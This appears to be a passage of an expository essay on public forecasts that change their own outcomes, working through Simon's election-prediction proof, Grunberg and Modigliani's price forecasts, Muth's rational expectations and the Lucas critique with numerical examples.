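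They solved the Holmes problem by letting each man choose his station at random, with carefully chosen odds. First they assigned each outcome a value to Moriarty and assumed that Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains. Catching Holmes is worth 100. If Holmes reaches Dover and escapes to the Continent, the outcome is worth −50. If Holmes gets out at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, the result is a draw, because Holmes is alive but still in England.

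| Value to Moriarty | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty goes to Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 60%. If Holmes also goes there, Moriarty's average result is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. If Holmes gets out at Canterbury, it is 0.4 × 100 = 40. Holmes therefore gains nothing by knowing Moriarty's odds. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 40%, Moriarty can likewise expect 40 whichever station he chooses. Neither man can do better by changing his odds, so they are in equilibrium. Moriarty then catches Holmes 48% of the time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted that Doyle had each man make his more probable choice, but that the story's happy ending made the odds look better for Holmes than they were.

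Both men can know this solution without upsetting it. An announcement that Holmes will get out at Canterbury defeats itself, but announcing that he will do so with probability 60% gives neither man a reason to change his odds. Foresight and equilibrium are therefore compatible even on the train, if foresight means knowing the other man's odds and not his actual choice. The solution is a little fragile, since a man who expects the same result from either station has no positive reason to keep to the exact odds. But if he departed from them predictably, his opponent could take advantage.

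### From Vienna to the proofs of 1954

Friedrich Hayek, who had directed the Vienna institute before Morgenstern, treated correct foresight as part of what equilibrium means, not as something people must have before an economy can reach it. He argued this in *Economics and Knowledge*, apparently in reply to Morgenstern's 1935 paper, and remarked there that several recent attempts to take economic theory beyond traditional equilibrium analysis had come to centre on the question of foresight. In Hayek's equilibrium, people's expectations are right on the points that matter to their plans, so nobody has cause to revise them. This requires much less than unlimited foresight, since a wheat grower can be right about the price without knowing anything about the other growers, and a correct public forecast is similar in this respect.

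Palacio-Vera presents the 1954 proofs as a response to the debate Merton started with his essay on self-fulfilling prophecies. The problem also had an older, Viennese source in Morgenstern's *Wirtschaftsprognose*, which Grunberg and Modigliani cited for the infinite regress. Herbert Simon took up the same problem for elections, where pollsters make the forecasts and voters react to them.

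## Simon's proof that an election forecast can be correct

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, published *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1954. He wanted to know when a published election forecast will come true even though voters react to it. Perdomo notes that Simon said in his introduction that he had learned of this problem from Hayek. Simon concluded that a pollster can, in principle, publish a forecast that allows for the reaction and comes true.

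In 1948 George Gallup, the best-known pollster, forecast that Thomas Dewey would win the American presidency, but Harry Truman won. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, lists "Dewey will win" as an example of a self-defeating prediction. It is hard to establish that the forecast defeated itself, because the pollsters had stopped interviewing before the campaign ended and voters may have changed their minds for other reasons. But if the forecast did lose Dewey votes, a more accurate poll would not have been enough to make it correct.

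### Why voters follow a forecast or resist it

In Simon's definition, a bandwagon effect occurs when people are more likely to vote for a candidate if they expect that candidate to win than if they expect the candidate to lose. An underdog effect occurs when they are less likely to. Both can occur in the same electorate, and their net effect on the vote share then depends on which is larger.

Following the crowd can be reasonable. When Walter Mondale was far behind Ronald Reagan in the polls in 1984, he said, "Polls do not vote, people vote." Cukierman (1986), in *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls*, took this to mean that Mondale thought favorable polls could win Reagan more votes, and suggested how they might. Voters who don't know how able the candidates are can't rely on the candidates' own claims. But a poll partly reflects what better-informed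 voters know, so a large lead suggests that the leader is more able.

The lead may also have another cause, such as a general shift of opinion to the right. Uninformed voters can't tell the two causes apart, so they attribute part of the lead to ability even when the shift explains all of it. The right-wing candidate then wins by more than if there had been no poll, or if everyone had known the candidates' abilities. The model therefore produces a bandwagon effect even though no voter in it wants to be on the winning side.

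An underdog effect can be reasonable too. Scriven describes voters who want a candidate to see that he has some support but don't want him elected. They will vote for him if he is forecast to lose and desert him if he is forecast to win. Scriven distinguishes them from "contrapredictive" people, who want to prove the forecaster wrong, as Holmes wants to prove Moriarty wrong. These voters are only reconsidering their own choice in light of what others are going to do.

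### The proof and its two assumptions

Suppose candidates A and B are running in an election. Let I be the share of the vote that A would get without a published forecast, P the share that the pollster publicly forecasts for A, and V the share that A then gets. Simon treated V as a function of P, so it is the same as the reaction function R(P). The forecast is correct if V = P.

Simon's proof is the one given earlier, that any unbroken curve in a square has to meet the diagonal. *Performative Prediction* calls it "Simon's argument".

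Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the intermediate value theorem is enough for a race between two candidates, because B gets every vote that A does not and there is only one number to forecast. Brouwer's theorem becomes useful with three candidates, when the possible forecasts form a triangle and each corner represents a different candidate winning every vote. If the three vote shares vary continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast is correct for all three candidates.

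Vote shares always satisfy the first assumption, that the outcome stays within fixed limits, but sometimes the only correct forecast lies at one of those limits. Suppose that A would get 60% without a forecast, and that a strong bandwagon effect adds one point to A's vote for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The vote then stays at least ten points above the forecast until the vote reaches 100%, so only a forecast of 100% is correct. Such a result is hardly plausible, but the theorem does not exclude it.

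The second assumption, continuity, means a very small change in the published figure never shifts a large block of votes. Suppose A would get 55% of the vote without a forecast, but supporters who make up ten points of that share desert as soon as the forecast puts A above 50%. A then gets 55% after any forecast up to 50% and 45% after any higher one, so no forecast is correct. If the same supporters left gradually as the forecast rose from 50% to 51%, a forecast of about 50.45% would be correct.

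Scriven thought it highly plausible that the response sometimes jumps at 50%, because that is where the forecast winner changes. He complained that Simon had summarised the result inaccurately, since it shows only that correct public forecasts are possible under some circumstances. The physicist John Barrow went further and denied that Brouwer's theorem applies to discrete choices such as votes.

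Scriven also thought that a sudden bandwagon could rule out a correct forecast in the same way, but he was wrong about this. Suppose A would get 45% without a forecast, and gains ten points as soon as the forecast puts A above 50%. Then forecasts of 45% and 55% would both be correct. An upward jump can't take the curve from above the diagonal to below it, so it can't make the curve miss the diagonal.

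If voters react to a forecast only by joining the bandwagon, a correct forecast exists however abruptly they respond. This follows from a fixed-point theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, points out that using this theorem in place of Brouwer's requires monotonicity instead of continuity. Here, monotonicity means that a higher forecast never lowers the vote. Simon's proof needs continuity only because some voters may favor the underdog.

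### A worked example

Suppose again that A would get 60% without a forecast. Assume that a forecast of a tie leaves this unchanged, and that for every ten points by which the forecast exceeds 50%, A loses four points to an underdog effect. With shares written as decimals,

V = 0.60 − 0.4(P − 0.5).

If the pollster publishes the private forecast of 60%, A gets 0.60 − 0.04 = 56%, and the forecast is four points too high. To find the correct forecast, set V equal to P:

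P = 0.60 − 0.4P + 0.20, so 1.4P = 0.80 and P = 0.571.

The pollster should publish 57.1%, and A will then get 57.1%.

With a bandwagon effect of the same strength, the formula is V = 0.60 + 0.4(P − 0.5). Publishing a forecast of 60% gives A 64% of the vote, so the forecast is four points too low. Setting V equal to P gives 0.6P = 0.40, so the correct forecast is 66.7%.

Although the two effects are equally strong, the underdog effect requires a correction of less than three points and the bandwagon effect one of nearly seven. Under the underdog effect, lowering the forecast also weakens the reaction, so the pollster doesn't have to lower it by the full four points. Under the bandwagon effect, raising the forecast attracts more followers, so the pollster has to raise it further to account for them.

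Both answers come from one formula. If V = I + k(P − 0.5), where k is positive for a bandwagon and negative for an underdog effect, then the correct forecast is

P* = 0.5 + (I − 0.5)/(1 − k).

A's margin above one half is divided by 1 − k. In the example, the ten-point margin becomes 10/1.4 = 7.1 points or 10/0.6 = 16.7 points. As k approaches 1, the correct forecast moves towards 100%, or towards 0% if A is behind, so a small error in estimating a strong bandwagon effect can cause a large error in the forecast.

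### Whether publication can change the winner

In the worked example, A wins if the pollster publishes the correct forecast, whichever way voters react. Other two-candidate races may have several correct forecasts, but under mild conditions at least one of them leaves the winner unchanged. If A would win without a forecast, and a forecast of a tie would not change the vote, then the curve is above the diagonal at P = 50%. It can't be above the diagonal at P = 100%, so if it is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere between these points, which gives a correct forecast that A will win. If the only reaction is an underdog effect, no correct forecast can say that A will lose, because such a forecast would raise A's vote further above one half.

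An incorrect forecast can change who wins. Suppose A would get 52% without a forecast and the underdog effect is as strong as before. If a pollster predicts 60% for A, A's vote falls to 48% and A loses. If the pollster had published the correct forecast, 51.4%, A would have won.

A dishonest pollster is harder to catch when there is a bandwagon effect. Suppose A would again get 52% of the vote without a forecast, and the bandwagon effect has the same strength as before. A pollster who wants A to lose can publish a forecast of 40%, and A then gets 48% and loses. The forecast was eight points too low, but it correctly predicted the winner, and many people judge election forecasts by that alone.

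If the bandwagon effect is stronger, the pollster can choose the winner without publishing a wrong number. Suppose that each point by which A's forecast is above or below 50% moves A's vote two points in the same direction, up to a limit of 15 points because the other voters never change their minds. A would still get 52% without a forecast. If the pollster publishes 67%, A gains the full 15 points and gets 67%. If the pollster publishes 37%, A loses 15 points and gets 37%. Both forecasts are correct, as is a forecast of 48%. Heitzig, writing about AI systems that answer questions, says that choosing among the correct answers in such cases is itself an act.

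With three candidates, a forecast can change the winner even when it is the only correct one. Scriven mentions voters who like A best but would vote for B to stop C if A had no chance. Suppose that without a forecast A would get 20%, B 38% and C 42%, so C would win. Half of A's supporters would switch to B if the forecast put A at 0%, and none would switch if it put A at 40% or more. Between those figures, the number who switch falls steadily. If the forecast puts A at a%, A gets (10 + a/4)%, so the only correct forecast for A is 13.3%. The other 6.7 points of A's original 20 go to B, who wins with 44.7% against 42% for C.

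The pollster in this example has manipulated nobody. The forecast told A's supporters how the others would vote, and they used it to get a result they preferred. But a supporter of C may well disagree, especially if the pollster's interviews had put C in front. A pollster who publishes adjusted figures has to explain the adjustment, and that explanation depends on a theory of how voters will behave.

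This is partly why *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of machine-learning work on predictions that change what they predict, advises against Simon's kind of adjustment for elections. It acknowledges that modelling voters' reactions might make a forecast more accurate, but recommends a simple forecast that outsiders can audit and that does not try to manipulate voters. The advice is sensible, though a simple forecast can also move votes. In the three-candidate race, publishing the unadjusted figures of 20% for A, 38% for B and 42% for C would change the result to 15%, 43% and 42%. B would still win, although the forecast had named C.

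### What the pollster has to know

Scriven observed that Simon's method works only because the pollster knows two things that the voters do not: the "uncontaminated vote", which is the share I that a candidate would get without a forecast, and how the vote responds to the forecast. Under the theorem, a correct forecast exists once both are given, but the pollster has to find them some other way.

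Polls can estimate the uncontaminated vote, though in a modern campaign the people interviewed have usually seen earlier polls and may already have reacted to them. Polls are also subject to ordinary errors. Suppose the poll puts A at 62% when the true figure is 60%, and the pollster correctly allows for the bandwagon in the worked example. The published forecast is then 70% and A gets 68%. The forecast is two points too high, the same error as in the poll, and A gets 1.3 points more than if the forecast had been correct.

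Scriven thought voters' response to a forecast was only a little harder to find than the uncontaminated vote. This seems too optimistic. An election shows how people voted after the forecasts they saw, and nobody can rerun it with a different forecast. The next election has different candidates and perhaps a public with more or less faith in polls. The pollster may not even know whether the bandwagon or the underdog effect is larger.

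Adjusting a forecast for the wrong voter reaction can produce a larger error than not adjusting it. In the worked example, the pollster would publish 57.1% if they assumed an underdog effect, 60% if they assumed no reaction, and 66.7% if they assumed a bandwagon effect. The table gives each forecast's error, in percentage points, under each response.

| What voters actually do | Publish 57.1% | Publish 60% | Publish 66.7% |
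|---|---|---|---|
| Underdog effect | correct | 4.0 too high | 13.3 too high |
| No reaction | 2.9 too low | correct | 6.7 too high |
| Bandwagon effect | 5.7 too low | 4.0 too low | correct |

The unadjusted forecast is off by at most four points, and no other forecast has a smaller worst error across the three cases. A pollster who thinks either effect might be present, but does not know which, therefore has a good reason to publish the poll unadjusted. Simon's adjustment is worth making when there is good evidence about the direction and size of the response.

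Voters who learn that the pollster found 60% and published 57.1% to allow for underdog voting might react to the 60% instead, which could make the published forecast wrong. Scriven answered that knowing about the adjustment gives voters no good reason to ignore the published figure, because the pollster has already allowed for the chance that they will ignore it. A voter who wants to know what the others will do should also use 57.1%, since 60% is the result expected if no forecast is published. But voters may not reason like this, so the pollster's response function has to describe how people behave when they know, or suspect, that the figure has been adjusted.

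Scriven listed other things that could spoil the forecast, including alliances between groups of voters, rumours and a suspicion that the pollster is manipulating the result. He also imagined a rich voter who wants to prove the pollster wrong and could pay for a second poll and a study of how voters respond. This voter would then know as much as the pollster. Scriven thought this would be enough to foil the forecast, at least if the pollster has promised the exact percentage.

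## Grunberg and Modigliani's proof for prices, and rational expectations

Simon's proof was about votes, but Morgenstern had objected to business forecasts, which mostly concern prices and output. In the same year as Simon, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a forecaster could correctly announce the price of an ordinary commodity to its producers.

### Producers who plan on a forecast

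Producers must decide how much to make before they know the selling price, so they plan on the price they expect. A published forecast P changes that expectation, which changes output, and output determines the market price p. Palacio-Vera describes the model as a set of simultaneous equations whose solution is the correct private forecast if no forecast is published. If one is published, the solution depends on P, so p = R(P).

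Take a crop that buyers will pay 100 − Q for when growers bring Q units to market. Growers plan 1.5 units for every unit of price they expect. If they all believe the published forecast, they grow 1.5P units, and the price is

R(P) = 100 − 1.5P.

Setting the price equal to the forecast gives 2.5P = 100, so the correct public forecast is 40. Growers who hear it produce 60 units, and buyers pay 40 for each.

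Without a public forecast, growers who expected a price of 50 would grow 75 units, and the price would be 25. The correct private forecast is therefore 25, but a forecaster who published that figure would be wrong, because growers who believed it would grow only 37.5 units and the price would be 62.5.

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast exists if R is continuous and bounded. They used Brouwer's theorem, as Simon did, but the bounds on a price need an argument. In the example, the price cannot exceed 100 because nobody will pay more than that, even for the first unit. A forecast of 80 would lead growers to produce 120 units, and the formula would give a price of −20. But growers would leave the surplus in the fields rather than pay anyone to take it, so the price stops at zero. With these limits, the curve of R stays inside a square and has to meet the diagonal.

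*The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (1998) remarks that Grunberg and Modigliani did not model explicitly how the market arrives at its price. Their proof works without such a model for any market whose reaction function meets the two conditions, but a forecaster would need one to work out the actual price.

The theorem also covers several prices at once. Suppose the growers can plant wheat or barley, and each unit on the expected price of one crop takes half a unit of output away from the other. With suitable demand for barley, the two reaction functions are

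wheat price = 100 − 1.5W + 0.5B

barley price = 76 − 1.5B + 0.5W,

where W and B are the published forecasts. The only pair that comes true is 48 for wheat and 40 for barley. A forecaster who kept to 40 for wheat, the right answer when there was only one crop, would see wheat sell for 60 even with the barley forecast at 40.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions". If an economist can work out what will happen when nobody hears the forecast, publishing it adds no obstacle in principle. More than thirty years later, Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative. However, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had already found that a correct alternative may not exist under uncertainty.

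Public forecasting is harder than the conclusion suggests, because the economist, like Simon's pollster, also has to know how people will react to the forecast. If the economist knew what buyers would pay, a survey of growers' current expectations would be enough to forecast 25 privately, but not to forecast 40 publicly.

### How far growers believe the forecaster

The forecast of 40 is correct only if growers believe it completely. Suppose they give it half weight and otherwise stick to their expectation of 50. They then plan on a price of 0.5P + 25, and the market price is

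R(P) = 100 − 1.5(0.5P + 25) = 62.5 − 0.75P.

The correct public forecast is now 62.5/1.75, or about 35.7, only because growers' trust in the forecaster has changed. Buyers still want the same amount at each price, and growers still respond to their expectations in the same way.

| Weight growers give the forecast | Price after a forecast of P | Correct public forecast | Price if the forecaster publishes 40 |
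|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| One quarter | 43.75 − 0.375P | 31.8 | 28.75 |
| One half | 62.5 − 0.75P | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Full | 100 − 1.5P | 40 | 40 |

Two economists with identical models of the market could therefore publish different prices and both be right, if one had a better reputation than the other. A forecaster's reputation also depends on past accuracy, so the correct forecast may change from year to year even if the market doesn't.

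The forecaster will rarely know the weight exactly. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies a similar problem, in which a policymaker acts on a forecast and the forecaster is unsure how strongly. A forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error generally publishes a biased forecast, one that is too high or too low on average, because accepting some bias can reduce the variance.

The same trade-off arises with the growers. Suppose they are equally likely to believe the forecast fully or to ignore it. If the forecaster publishes 35.7, the price is either 46.4 or 25. The forecast is then 10.7 too low or 10.7 too high, so it is right on average, with an average squared error of about 115. If the forecaster publishes 37.9 instead, the price is either 43.1 or 25. The forecast is then too high by 3.9 on average, but its average squared error is only 97. Moving the forecast towards 50,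 which growers expected anyway, makes it matter less whether they believe it. A forecaster who knew how much weight growers would give the forecast would have no reason to do this and could publish the correct figure.

### Markets that settle and markets that don't

Other economists soon took up the problem. Devletoglou (1961), in *Correct Public Prediction and the Stability of Equilibrium*, linked it to whether a market settles down by itself. Kemp (1962), in *Economic forecasting when the subject of the forecast is influenced*, also studied forecasts that affect their own subject.

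The crop market shows why stability matters. If growers expect last year's price to continue, and that price was 50, the next three prices are 25, 62.5 and 6.25. The swings grow until the price hits its limits. If growers believed a public forecast of 40, the swings would end in one season. In this example, a public forecast is therefore most useful when the market wouldn't find the right price without one. Kurt Rothschild studied such cycles in 1964 for forecasts that are only partly correct.

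Palacio-Vera's 2023 model also includes learning. It has hermits, who avoid what they expect most others to do, and trackers, who copy it. After each round, everyone corrects their expectation by a fraction α of their last error.

Suppose all the drivers are hermits, and the share who take route A is one minus the share they expected to find there. The correct forecast is 50%. If they expect 30%, then 70% take it. If they correct the whole error (α = 1), they expect 70% the next day and 30% take it, and the traffic alternates between these figures forever. If they correct three quarters of each error, their expectations go from 30% to 60%, then 45%, then 52.5%, and they eventually split evenly between the routes. Adding trackers makes the swings smaller still. When the two types are equally common, their reactions cancel, and the traffic settles after one round.

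Palacio-Vera concludes that a forecaster facing enough hermits does not need to know how much the public will believe a forecast. If the forecaster announces 50% and drivers only half believe it, the forecast will be wrong on the first day but right in the end. This is an easier test than in the 1954 proofs, which require the forecast to be right the first time. It suits commuting, which people repeat every day, better than the price of this year's harvest. Even with commuting, traffic has to settle before a new road or factory changes the correct forecast.

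If everyone is a tracker, any forecast that people fully believe comes true. A forecaster who has no idea what a bank's depositors would do without a forecast can announce that seven in eight will keep their money there, and seven in eight will. In this case a public forecast is easier to get right than a private one, the opposite of what Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion would suggest.

In Palacio-Vera's example of partial belief, the forecaster announces 7/8 but knows that the actual share will be half the published figure, so the public forecast is wrong and a private forecast of 7/16 is right. Palacio-Vera concludes that no correct public forecast is possible when trackers only partly believe the forecaster, and that the 1954 results hold only for groups with enough hermits. This goes too far. The theorem guarantees that a correct public forecast exists, and if the share is half of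 whatever the forecaster announces, that forecast is zero, although the bank would not welcome it.

### Muth's growers already know

Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that a forecaster might know more about the price than producers did. John Muth, an economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Simon and Modigliani also worked, dropped that assumption. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), he proposed that firms' expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, given the same information. He called such expectations "rational".

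The market in Muth's paper works like the one above, with a delay between planning and selling. Let p be the price and pᵉ the price growers expect, both measured as differences from the equilibrium price. For each unit by which the price rises, buyers take β units less. For each unit by which the expected price rises, growers supply γ units more. The weather adds a random amount u to the harvest, with an average of zero. Since buyers take everything the growers produce,

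−βp = γpᵉ + u, so p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β.

The weather term averages zero, so the theory predicts a price of −(γ/β)pᵉ. Growers' expectations agree with this prediction only if pᵉ = 0, that is, if they expect the equilibrium price. In the earlier example, β is 1, γ is 1.5 and the equilibrium price is 40. Muth's growers therefore expect 40 before anyone publishes a forecast, and they are wrong only because of the weather.

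This is the same fixed point that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster sought. *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* credits Grunberg and Modigliani with posing and formally addressing the existence problem for rational expectations seven years before Muth introduced the term. Muth acknowledged their paper but needed no existence proof, because his market model used linear equations, whose solution can be calculated directly.

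Muth argued mainly that wrong expectations create a chance to profit. If growers expected 50 when the price was going to be 25, anyone who knew better could make money by farming based on a better estimate, buying and selling stocks of the crop, or selling forecasts to the growers. If half the growers learned to plan on the true price and the rest still planned on 50, the price would be 35.7, the same as when all of them half believed a correct forecast. This chance disappears only when the average expectation reaches 40.

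Muth inferred that a public prediction, in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, would have "no substantial effect" on the economy unless it drew on inside information. Growers who already expect 40 learn nothing when an economist announces 40. If the economist announces 60 without having any new facts, they have no reason to revise their expectation. The reaction function is then flat, as it is for an eclipse. Unlike people watching an eclipse, growers could change the outcome, but they have no reason to change their plans in response to the forecast.

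Publishing a forecast can change the price when the forecaster knows something the growers don't. Suppose only the forecaster knows that a drought will reduce the harvest by 10 units. The growers expect a price of 40, so they plan 60 units and harvest 50, and the price is 50. If the forecaster announces the drought before planting, the correct price forecast is 44. The growers then plan 66 units and harvest 56, and the price is 44. Publication lowers the price by 6 because the growers learn about the drought and plan a larger crop.

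Muth allowed that individual firms may forecast badly. If half the growers expect 30 and half expect 50, together they still produce 60 units and the price is 40. A published forecast of 40 would leave the price unchanged but help both groups plan better. So, as Muth said, the theory does not quite imply that economics is worthless to a firm. The argument requires the growers' errors to be largely independent. If they all believed the same newsletter's forecast of 50, their errors would add up instead of cancelling.

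Muth cited some evidence for the idea. He reported that studies had found an industry's average expectation to be more accurate than simple forecasting rules and as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, although individual firms disagreed widely. The studies had also found that firms usually predicted smaller changes than took place. We should expect this even from good forecasters, because actual prices move with the weather as well as with everything growers can foresee, and so vary more than the best forecasts do.

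The profit argument is weaker than it looks, because what one grower should expect depends on what the others expect. If everyone else expects 50, the price will be 25, and a grower who has worked out the equilibrium and plans on 40 is wrong too. The incentive to predict correctly therefore doesn't guarantee that all growers will expect 40. In a market where growers respond this strongly to the expected price, an announcement might still help even if it contained no new facts about supply or demand, because each grower would learn what the others were likely to expect.

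Muth's paper attracted little attention at first. Hoover and Young (2013), in *Rational Expectations*, the record of a panel of economists who had seen the idea spread, counted 38 citations in economics journals for the phrase "rational expectations" in the 1960s and 3,150 in the 1980s. One panellist, Robert Lucas, said Muth's innovation was to determine prices and expectations together, with people's behaviour producing a series of prices and those prices leading people to form the expectations behind that behaviour. Another, Neil Wallace, called rational expectations an equilibrium concept. In any ordinary model of supply and demand, nobody thinks they are trading at 10 when the equilibrium price is 5, and Muth extended this to prices that people have yet to see.

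### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. Economists fitted these models to past data, changed the policy in the equations and calculated what would follow. In 1976 Lucas argued that economists could in principle learn nothing useful from such calculations about the policies' effects, even if the models forecast well in the short run. People plan with the existing policy in mind, so if they learn that it has changed, they plan differently, and the relationships in the old data no longer hold. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, and Perdomo considers the problem of forecasts that change their own outcomes central to it.

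Suppose an economist has watched the crop market for twenty years. Every year growers have expected a price of 40 and planned 60 units, so the economist's model treats 60 units as the normal harvest. It forecasts each harvest well, apart from the weather. The government then announces that it will buy 25 units every year whatever the price. The model still predicts a harvest of 60 units, which would leave 35 for other buyers, so the economist predicts a price of 65. But the growers have also heard the announcement. They expect a price of 50, plan 75 units and receive the price they expected. The policy therefore raises the price by 10 instead of the 25 the economist predicted.

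The economist's figure would have been right if the government had started buying without warning after the growers had planted. It is wrong when growers know about the policy in advance, just as the private forecast of 25 became wrong once someone published it. As with the forecast, the economist has to include the growers' expectations in the model and look for a price at which those expectations match the outcome.

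Muth had already shown how a relationship in past data could depend on the market that produced it. Suppose each disturbance to supply is permanent, such as the loss of some farmland. If the loss unexpectedly takes 10 units off the harvest, the price rises from 40 to 50. Growers should then expect a price of 44 the following year, which is two fifths of the way from their old forecast to the latest price. In general the fraction is β/(β + γ). An economist could estimate this fraction accurately from past prices and expectations, but it would be wrong after a policy changed how buyers respond to the price. If the disturbances were temporary, like a single drought, the right fraction would be zero.

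This problem is worse the faster people notice a policy and change their plans. If the growers had ignored the government's announcement, the old model would have predicted the first year's price correctly. Lucas's argument is strongest for lasting, well-publicised policies, which are also the ones governments most want to evaluate.

### Simon's objection to the word "rational"

In his paper, Muth cites Simon for the view that theories that assume rationality fail to explain how economies change over time, and replies that dynamic economic models "do not assume enough rationality". Lucas told the panel how odd it was for Muth, a shy graduate student, to challenge the most respected professor in the school, who remained a huge influence on him.

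They had been working on the same project. Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* traces both Muth's rational expectations and Simon's bounded rationality, the study of how people decide with limited knowledge and computing power, to Carnegie research funded by the US Air Force and Navy. The clients wanted rules for setting production and staffing, so a proof that a good rule existed was no use to them without the rule. A middle manager had to be able to work out the rule in a few hours on a desk calculator, and a clerk to update it in five minutes a month.

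Simon proved that planners can treat an uncertain quantity as if it were certain to equal its average if their costs are quadratic, which roughly means that the cost of an error grows with its square. Simon's result saved a great deal of calculation, because a manager needed only one sales forecast and not the probability of every possible sales figure. Muth used the same simplification to describe how expectations form in markets.

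Simon objected to the name "rational expectations" in a 1978 lecture, *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*. He argued that Muth's expectations are the best ones to hold only if errors have quadratic costs, and that the theory ignores people who form coalitions or try to outguess each other, as Holmes and Moriarty do. He therefore thought the word "rational" gave these expectations unwarranted legitimacy, and he preferred to call them "consistent expectations".

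Simon's term is the better one for a fixed point, where people's expectations only have to match what happens, however they were formed and whether or not they serve people well. The depositors who ruined Merton's bank expected it to fail, and it did, so by the end their expectations were consistent.

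## When no correct public forecast exists

### Whole votes and shared thresholds

Simon's proof assumes that the vote can change by any amount, however small, but votes come in whole numbers, as the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected in 1982. According to MacTutor's *Karl Egil Aubert*, he also denied that mathematics alone can establish facts, even facts about what is possible, and he called the proof redundant because experience had already shown that published election forecasts can come true. He also thought that Simon had used a needlessly grand theorem. In a 1984 essay, excerpted in MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, he remarked that in many academic circles nothing impresses or silences a colleague better than a deep mathematical theorem.

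Simon replied to the first paper, and in 1983 Aubert answered that Simon was wrong to believe that any mathematical deduction from empirical premises must lead to empirically valid conclusions. Aubert added that the premise in this case, the continuity of the reaction function, was "empirically meaningless".

The proof that a correct forecast exists assumes continuity, which is never exactly true of votes because they come in whole numbers. A premise that is only nearly true can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose 1,001 people vote, and candidate A always gets 1,001 votes minus the number forecast. A forecast of 500 gives A 501 votes, and a forecast of 501 gives A 500. Only a forecast of 500.5 would match the result, but nobody can get half a vote, so no forecast is correct.

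The best forecast in this example is wrong by one vote, and a similar limit holds more generally. If raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than m votes, then at least one forecast is wrong by at most (m + 1)/2 votes. A forecast of zero can't be too high, and a forecast equal to the size of the electorate can't be too low. So, as the forecast rises from zero one vote at a time, either some forecast is exactly right or one that is too low is followed by one that is too high. The errors of those two neighbouring forecasts add up to at most m + 1, because the result moves by at most m and the forecast by one, so the smaller error is at most half of that. In an electorate of a million with m = 100, some forecast is within 50 votes of the result, or 0.005 of a percentage point.

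Pollsters round their figures by more than this anyway. In the earlier example of an underdog effect, the exact solution was 57.142857…%, which no newspaper would print. If a pollster publishes 57.1%, A gets 57.16%, and if the pollster publishes 57.2%, A gets 57.12%. Both forecasts miss by less than 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would call a failure.

Aubert's charge of redundancy is weaker. A published forecast may come true because voters ignored it, or by luck. Morgenstern's argument was about forecasts that people act on, and successful polls are not evidence that anyone acted on them.

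Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997), and soon afterwards Barrow revived the objection about whole numbers in his book *Impossibility*. In *Taking it to the limits* (1998), a review of the book for Times Higher Education, the economist Steven Durlauf wrote that Barrow's objection "completely misses the point". Durlauf argued that Simon meant to show only that it is logically possible for a poll to be published and still be accurate, which holds whether or not votes are continuous. Barrow defended the objection in a letter three weeks later.

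Durlauf and Barrow were defending different claims, and both were right. One example of an electorate that reacts to a correct forecast is enough to prove that reaction and correct forecasting are consistent, and such examples are easy to construct with whole votes. But Simon's theorem guarantees a correct forecast for every continuous reaction. Whole votes remove that guarantee, though the loss is trivial if the steps are small.

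The steps are large when many people share a threshold. In the earlier example, A falls from 55% to 45% because supporters desert as soon as a forecast puts A above 50%. In an electorate of a million, m is then 100,000, and the best forecast is wrong by about 50,000 votes, or five points. Scriven noted an exception when A keeps its majority despite the desertions. If only 3% of voters desert, A gets 52% after any forecast of victory, so a forecast of 52% is correct.

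Few voters will treat a forecast of 50.3% as a sure victory, and those who do react will probably do so at different figures. But a law can give everyone the same threshold. Suppose that a parliament admits only parties with at least 5% of the vote. A small party has 4%, and supporters of a larger ally will give it another two percentage points if the forecast puts it below 5%. It then gets 6% after any forecast below 5%, and 4% after any other. No forecast of its share is correct, and a forecast of whether it will enter parliament is always wrong.

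### A hearer who wants to prove the forecast wrong

Barrow also wrote that he had wanted to resolve an apparent conflict between Simon's result and theorems by Popper and the brain researcher Donald MacKay, which he understood to rule out forecasts of this kind. Durlauf thought that such arguments about free will added nothing to the formal analysis of economies. These arguments are mostly about predicting one person or one machine, and they do not contradict Simon's result.

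Popper started from the fact that a predicting computer is itself a physical system. To predict a world that includes itself, it must also predict its own calculations, and it can't complete that prediction before it has carried them out. This limits what a forecaster inside the system can know, but a pollster can estimate a vote share without a complete account of the world or of their own brain.

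MacKay imagined a scientist who predicts a person's choice from the state of that person's brain. If the person believes the prediction, the belief changes the brain, and the prediction may no longer hold. The scientist might allow for this and find a prediction that would be correct if the person believed it. But that prediction might be wrong if the person did not believe it, so the person could reject it without making a mistake.

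Simon's correct forecast has the same property for an electorate as a whole. If no one believed the forecast of 57.1%, A would get 60%, and the voters would have been right not to believe it. But if only one voter doesn't believe it, that voter is wrong, because one person's disbelief hardly affects the result. Each voter ought to believe the forecast, then, even though the electorate could make it false by collectively not believing it.

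Scriven defined "contrapredictive" people as those who would rather take their worst option unpredicted than their best option predicted. If a predictor tells such a person "you will turn your head left", the person turns it right, and vice versa, so no announcement can be correct.

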